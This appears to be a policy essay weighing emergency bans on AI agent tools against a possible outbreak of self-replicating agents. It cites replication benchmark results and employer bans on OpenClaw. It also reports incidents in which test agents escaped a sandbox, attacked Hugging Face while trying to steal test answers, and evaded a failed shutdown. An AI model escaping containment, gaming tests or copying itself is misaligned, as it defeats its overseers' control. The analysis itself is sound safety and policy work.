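The UK government's AI Security Institute splits replication into smaller tasks in a set of tests called RepliBench. Success rates on its replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it. The tasks are simpler than real replication, and the institute had seen no model try to replicate without being prompted.

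Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence at once. They told an agent on one computer to break into a second, install a model and an agent tool there, and get the copy running. Each target had one simple flaw and no other defenses. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Release | Runs that produced a working copy |
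|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, and its success rate was 15 percent if refusals count as failures.

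In another experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread across four computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. This was a single successful demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such a chain of copies would succeed. In laboratory runs with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 percent for the first copy to 9 percent for the second and 6 percent for the third. Multiplying those rates gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all three steps with one try at each, though software can keep trying.

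An outbreak grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody shuts it down. In these tests, copying took 30 to 60 minutes. At one attempt an hour, a copy that succeeds 6 percent of the time takes about 17 hours to make another copy, and one that succeeds 81 percent of the time takes about an hour and a quarter. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intruder.

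Real agents would spread much more slowly than this suggests. They would first have to find reachable, poorly secured machines with the costly processors that AI models run on. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it. They also point out that this hardware is getting cheaper. A computer able to run the smaller Qwen model rents for $1 to $2 an hour.

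These experiments also bear on a ban, because they show that replication needed no special tool. Air and colleagues used two open-source coding tools and a very simple program of their own, and adapted none of them to the task. The best result, 81 percent, came with the simple program. Each tool ran with different models, so the tests cannot show that the tools are equally good.

The UK AI Security Institute found that, on a software engineering test in late 2024, the best agent tools improved success rates by almost 40 percent over a basic tool. The gap appeared to be closing in the institute's latest tests. If that continues, banning the best tool would hinder an agent less and less.

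### OpenClaw and the employers' bans

The closest thing to a real ban on a named agent tool began in early 2026 and concerned OpenClaw. Peter Steinberger, a programmer working alone, had released it as a free, open-source tool in November 2025. It lets an AI model control a person's computer and use other programs there with little direction. Its popularity surged in January. Steinberger then joined OpenAI, which promised to keep OpenClaw open source, according to Briefly's *Meta and Other Tech Companies Ban OpenClaw Over Cybersecurity Concerns*.

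Employers quickly restricted OpenClaw. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a Wired report about Jason Grad, who told his startup's 20 employees to keep the tool off company hardware and away from work accounts. A Meta executive warned staff that they could lose their jobs for installing it on their regular work laptops. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026) reports that three large South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, also banned it, and that the country's government issued warnings. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* reports that government agencies and state-owned companies in China told employees not to install it on office devices.

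The employers that banned OpenClaw had good reasons. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists flaws that could let outsiders break in or feed the agent malicious content. OpenClaw also began deleting emails in bulk from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta. None of this involved agents copying themselves. The employers were worried about leaks and damage on their own machines, and a company can protect its machines by banning the tool even if everyone else keeps using it.

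The bans did not stop OpenClaw's growth. By March 20 it had 250,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works* (Sergey, 2026). Stars do not measure how many people ran the program, or how many ran it at work despite a ban. Sergey argues from an earlier case, in which some companies banned ChatGPT and employees kept trying to use it. His article appeared on the blog of a security company, which had an interest in telling readers that bans fail.

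Other users looked for a safer way to run OpenClaw. grith, which sells security software for agents, reports in *OpenClaw Got Banned. Here Is Why That Should Worry You* that the company Dubrink bought a separate computer for OpenClaw and kept that computer disconnected from company systems. Palazzolo wrote that Nvidia and several startups were working on safer versions for businesses.

Dubrink's solution of running the agent on a separate computer was better than banning OpenClaw by name, because it limits the damage from any agent that runs there. An employee who can't install OpenClaw can install another agent with the same access to email and files, and that agent may delete the same emails. The bans were still reasonable for a few weeks, since a company can forbid a program in an afternoon but needs longer to decide what agents in general may access.

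### An order against two named models

A government can enforce a ban much more easily when one company controls the product. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had unveiled days earlier. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover software flaws and potentially exploit them, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

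The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to take both models down for everyone. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reported that the company called the order disproportionate. The restrictions ended after 18 days. Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 returned only for a group of US organizations that the government had approved.

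This order applied to models rather than agent tools, and it followed a warning about what one model could do, not an outbreak. It still suggests what users could lose under a ban and when a ban could work. American customers lost access to the models because of a rule about foreigners. But the order took effect immediately, because the models ran on servers that Anthropic could control. No company could have shut off OpenClaw that way, because anyone who had downloaded it had a copy that would have kept working even if Steinberger had deleted the original that night.

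### The July break-in

The closest real case to an outbreak came a month later, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the model was trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers.

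The incident was a break-in by agents, not a spread of copies, but it shows how hard it could be to know what to ban. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own. Until then, a government that wanted to ban the responsible software would have had to guess. Even a correct guess would have helped little, because the models were running inside OpenAI's own test system, not in a tool that the public could download.

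According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had already used a piece of internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May, and had caused an outage in early July by compromising it. As in most of the aviation cases, the people in charge had some warning. OpenAI's remedies include tighter limits on network access, regular security tests, closer monitoring and a more centralized response to incidents. These would help whichever tool an agent was using.

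### A second escape and the halt system

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was tightening its research systems and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). On September 20, an agent in training found another gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the upgrades made after the July attack had proved insufficient.

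The second escape resembles the way attackers switched methods in aviation, since an agent used a different gap after engineers had worked on the earlier one. But nothing suggests that the agent had studied the July fixes. It came across a weakness while doing a search task, and a careful inspection might have found it too.

Monitoring flagged the September problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", in a statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). A safety case, also used in aviation and nuclear power, is an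 evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough.

The pause lasted until October 1, and OpenAI described the new arrangements in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The formal rules changed less than they seem to have, because the September agent was already supposed to be using a stored copy of the web, much as crews before 2001 were already supposed to lock the cockpit door.

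The halt system is a bigger change. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and stops their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It is also built to stop the models if it goes down itself. That addresses the failure in September, when a broken shutdown mechanism left the agent running. The halt system works against any agent on those computers, whatever it is doing and whichever tool it uses.

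The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. If people had decided to act immediately in September, they would have stopped the agent about 16 minutes after the breach instead of nearly three hours after it. In Palisade's tests, an agent took at least half an hour to copy itself, so stopping one that quickly could prevent even the first copy. But the system reaches only OpenAI's research computers. It could prevent an outbreak from starting there, but it could not stop copies already running on other people's computers.

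OpenAI also wants a safety case before each major training run, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The September incident illustrates the difficulty, since the argument for safety depended on an assumption about the network that turned out to be false.

### How much a ban on one tool would stop

The switching formula from airport security also applies to tool bans. The share of attempts a ban stops is the share that use the tool, times the share of those that are blocked, times the share of blocked attempts that do not succeed by switching to another tool.

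An attempt here means any effort by a person or by agents already running to start or continue a spread of agents. All the figures in the table are invented because nobody has measured these quantities for an outbreak.

| Case | Share using the tool | Share blocked | Share that switch and succeed | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many equivalent tools, skilled operators | 40% | 50% | 90% | 2% |
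| One dominant tool, skilled operators | 90% | 60% | 90% | 5% |
| One dominant tool, casual operators | 90% | 60% | 40% | 32% |
| Copies that already carry the tool and the model | 90% | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| One company's hosted model, which it switches off | 50% | 95% | 70% | 14% |

A permanent ban on one open-source tool would probably resemble the first two cases. As with the ban on small blades, equivalents would be easy to get, because people could download them. In mid-2025 the UK AI Security Institute examined 27,899 public listings of one type of add-on, which connects models to outside software and services. Most of those would be useless for spreading agents, but the number suggests how fast people write such software. A skilled programmer could also rename the banned tool and change enough of its code that a simple search would miss it.

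The fourth case is the most worrying. In Palisade's tests, the agents took their tool with them, and most of the successful copies needed nothing from outside once they were running. A law against distributing the tool would not directly affect these copies. It could stop people from launching more, but other measures would be needed to deal with those already running.

A ban also has to meet the conditions that justify a rule against the last attack. A repeat would be quite likely after an outbreak, because anyone who obtained the software could run it again without learning how it worked. That is a better reason to fear imitation than the failed shoe bomb was. But the first tool probably would not be much better than the next one, and the harm from banning it would depend on how many people used it for ordinary work. An end date is the condition a government could most easily meet.

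### The case for a short ban

In one respect, the case for a ban is stronger for an outbreak than for a bombing. Airports ban an object after an attack is over, to guard against another. An outbreak would still be running when the response began, so even a ban that worked for only three weeks could reduce the harm from it. Similarly, the emergency ban on liquids in 2006 was meant to protect flights while accomplices might still be free.

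Growth also makes small reductions in copying more valuable. Suppose 100 copies are running, each makes an average of 1.3 more before somebody shuts it down, and vulnerable machines are plentiful. The tenth round of copying would produce about 1,380 copies. If a ban cut the average by 10 percent, that round would produce about 480. If it cut the average by 30 percent, to 0.91, the round would produce about 39, and the outbreak would be dying out. Airport measures have no such threshold, where a modest reduction turns growth into decline.

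The ban could achieve such a reduction only if the outbreak depended on something a ban can affect, such as people starting new agents every day. They might do so, for example, because the tool is fashionable and they do not realize what their copy is doing. The OpenClaw craze makes this plausible. Many of them would stop if download sites removed the tool and their employer or cloud provider told them to stop. Casual operators are also the least likely to switch to another tool, since someone who followed a popular guide to set up one may not bother with another.

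A short ban might also stop the tool from fetching harmful add-ons or instructions. grith reported that 12 percent of the entries in OpenClaw's add-on registry were malicious. If an outbreak were spreading through a registry like that, the operator could close that single source quickly and with little effort, which would do more good than banning the tool.

An emergency ban on a tool should have an end date and a condition for renewal. It could last 30 days, for example, and be renewed only if investigators showed that new infections still depended on the tool. Without these limits, officials might leave the ban in place long after the outbreak had moved to other software.

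### What would work like a cockpit door

The equivalent of a cockpit door would protect something every copy needs. Computing power is the best candidate, because even a stolen model has to run somewhere. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, 1,000 copies of the smaller Qwen model would cost $24,000 to $48,000 a day. Companies that rent out computers could check who their customers are, look into sudden changes in a customer's usage, and cut off accounts that agents had stolen or opened without permission.

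This would work best if most providers did it, since agents or their operators could otherwise move to one that did not. It would also miss computers that agents had broken into, unless the owners noticed. Air and colleagues say that copying leaves visible traces, such as very large file transfers, but that legitimate AI work leaves many of the same ones. Every extra check would therefore flag mostly harmless customers, as the watchlist does. Cutting off a hospital's account by mistake would be a much greater burden than a phone call about a strange bill.

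Hardware requirements are also a weaker barrier than the cockpit door. The most powerful home computers can run the smaller Qwen models, according to Air and colleagues. If capable models keep shrinking, checks at large providers will cover a smaller share of the machines that could run them.

Protecting weights works only for models that developers have not released, and the Qwen models that copied themselves are already public. If thieves or agents copied the weights of a company's best model, the company could no longer withdraw it. But the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so keeping a closed model's weights safe may delay a given ability by only that long. That delay still helps if people use it to secure their systems.

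The most obvious remedy is to fix the flaw that the agents exploited. This would be urgent in any outbreak, and it would stop every agent that relies on that flaw, whatever its tool or model. But it is less like the cockpit door than it seems, because a capable agent may find another flaw. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, discover unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Against such a model, repairing one flaw could be another measure aimed at the last attack. Routine work that limits the damage from any break-in, such as giving each account only the access it needs, would stay useful for longer.

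OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends that governments take this broader approach by requiring model developers, companies that run models for others, and users to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in such rules because its own agents broke out, and the rules would spread responsibility to others. But the recommendation fits the July incident, in which agents also used login details that other organizations had left exposed to the public.

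Air and colleagues found that the largest AI companies have relaxed their safeguards against replication. By May 2026, Anthropic had dropped replication from the abilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI had stopped treating it as a reason to hold up a release. The companies may have had good reasons, since replication is only dangerous in combination with other abilities such as hacking. But they made these changes while success rates in replication tests were rising sharply, and someone should check that the other safeguards cover the gap.

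### Where the comparison fails

A ban on software tools is likely to block a smaller share of attempts than a ban on objects at an airport, even before anyone switches to other tools. Airport passengers all pass through a few checkpoints, and a knife confiscated there stays off the plane. Software has no such checkpoint, so a ban would have to be enforced on millions of computers, many of them abroad, and each deleted copy could be replaced within minutes.

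Agents would also switch methods faster than terrorists do. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen took ten months to move from an underwear bomb to printer cartridges, and it had to train people and build devices. Agents could try another tool within an hour, and Air and colleagues saw their agents choose different ways of transferring the model in different runs. Some outbreaks may adapt much less, since agents that depend on one tool and cannot write a replacement could fail as soon as it stops working. It would be unwise to count on that with models that already write software well.

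Deterrence is the best argument for the checkpoint, but it also applies only partly to a tool ban. Heavy penalties may deter someone considering launching agents, especially someone who can be identified. They would not have deterred the agents in July, which were trying to score well on a test and left the test environment without OpenAI intending it.

A more serious objection to a broad ban is that defenders use the same software. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the company investigated the July attack with GLM 5.2, an open-source model. Willison argued that unequal access to the best models was already making it harder to secure software. Airport rules rarely have this problem, because passengers do not need pocketknives to stop a hijacker. A ban on an agent tool could leave security staff working by hand against agents that make a new copy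 every hour. Any emergency order would need to exempt these staff, and someone would have to decide quickly who qualified.

The effect of banning a tool could be measured much better for AI agents than it ever was for airports. No one could test what share of terrorists would switch weapons and still succeed, so that share remained a guess. Testers could run the model from the outbreak on isolated machines, first with the banned tool and then with each likely replacement. If its success rate fell from 33 percent with the banned tool to 5 percent with the replacements, the tool would be hard for the agents to replace. If it fell only to 28 percent, the ban would do very little. About 40 runs with each tool would be enough to show the larger drop. At roughly an hour a run, a well-equipped laboratory could finish within days, long before a 30-day order came up for renewal.
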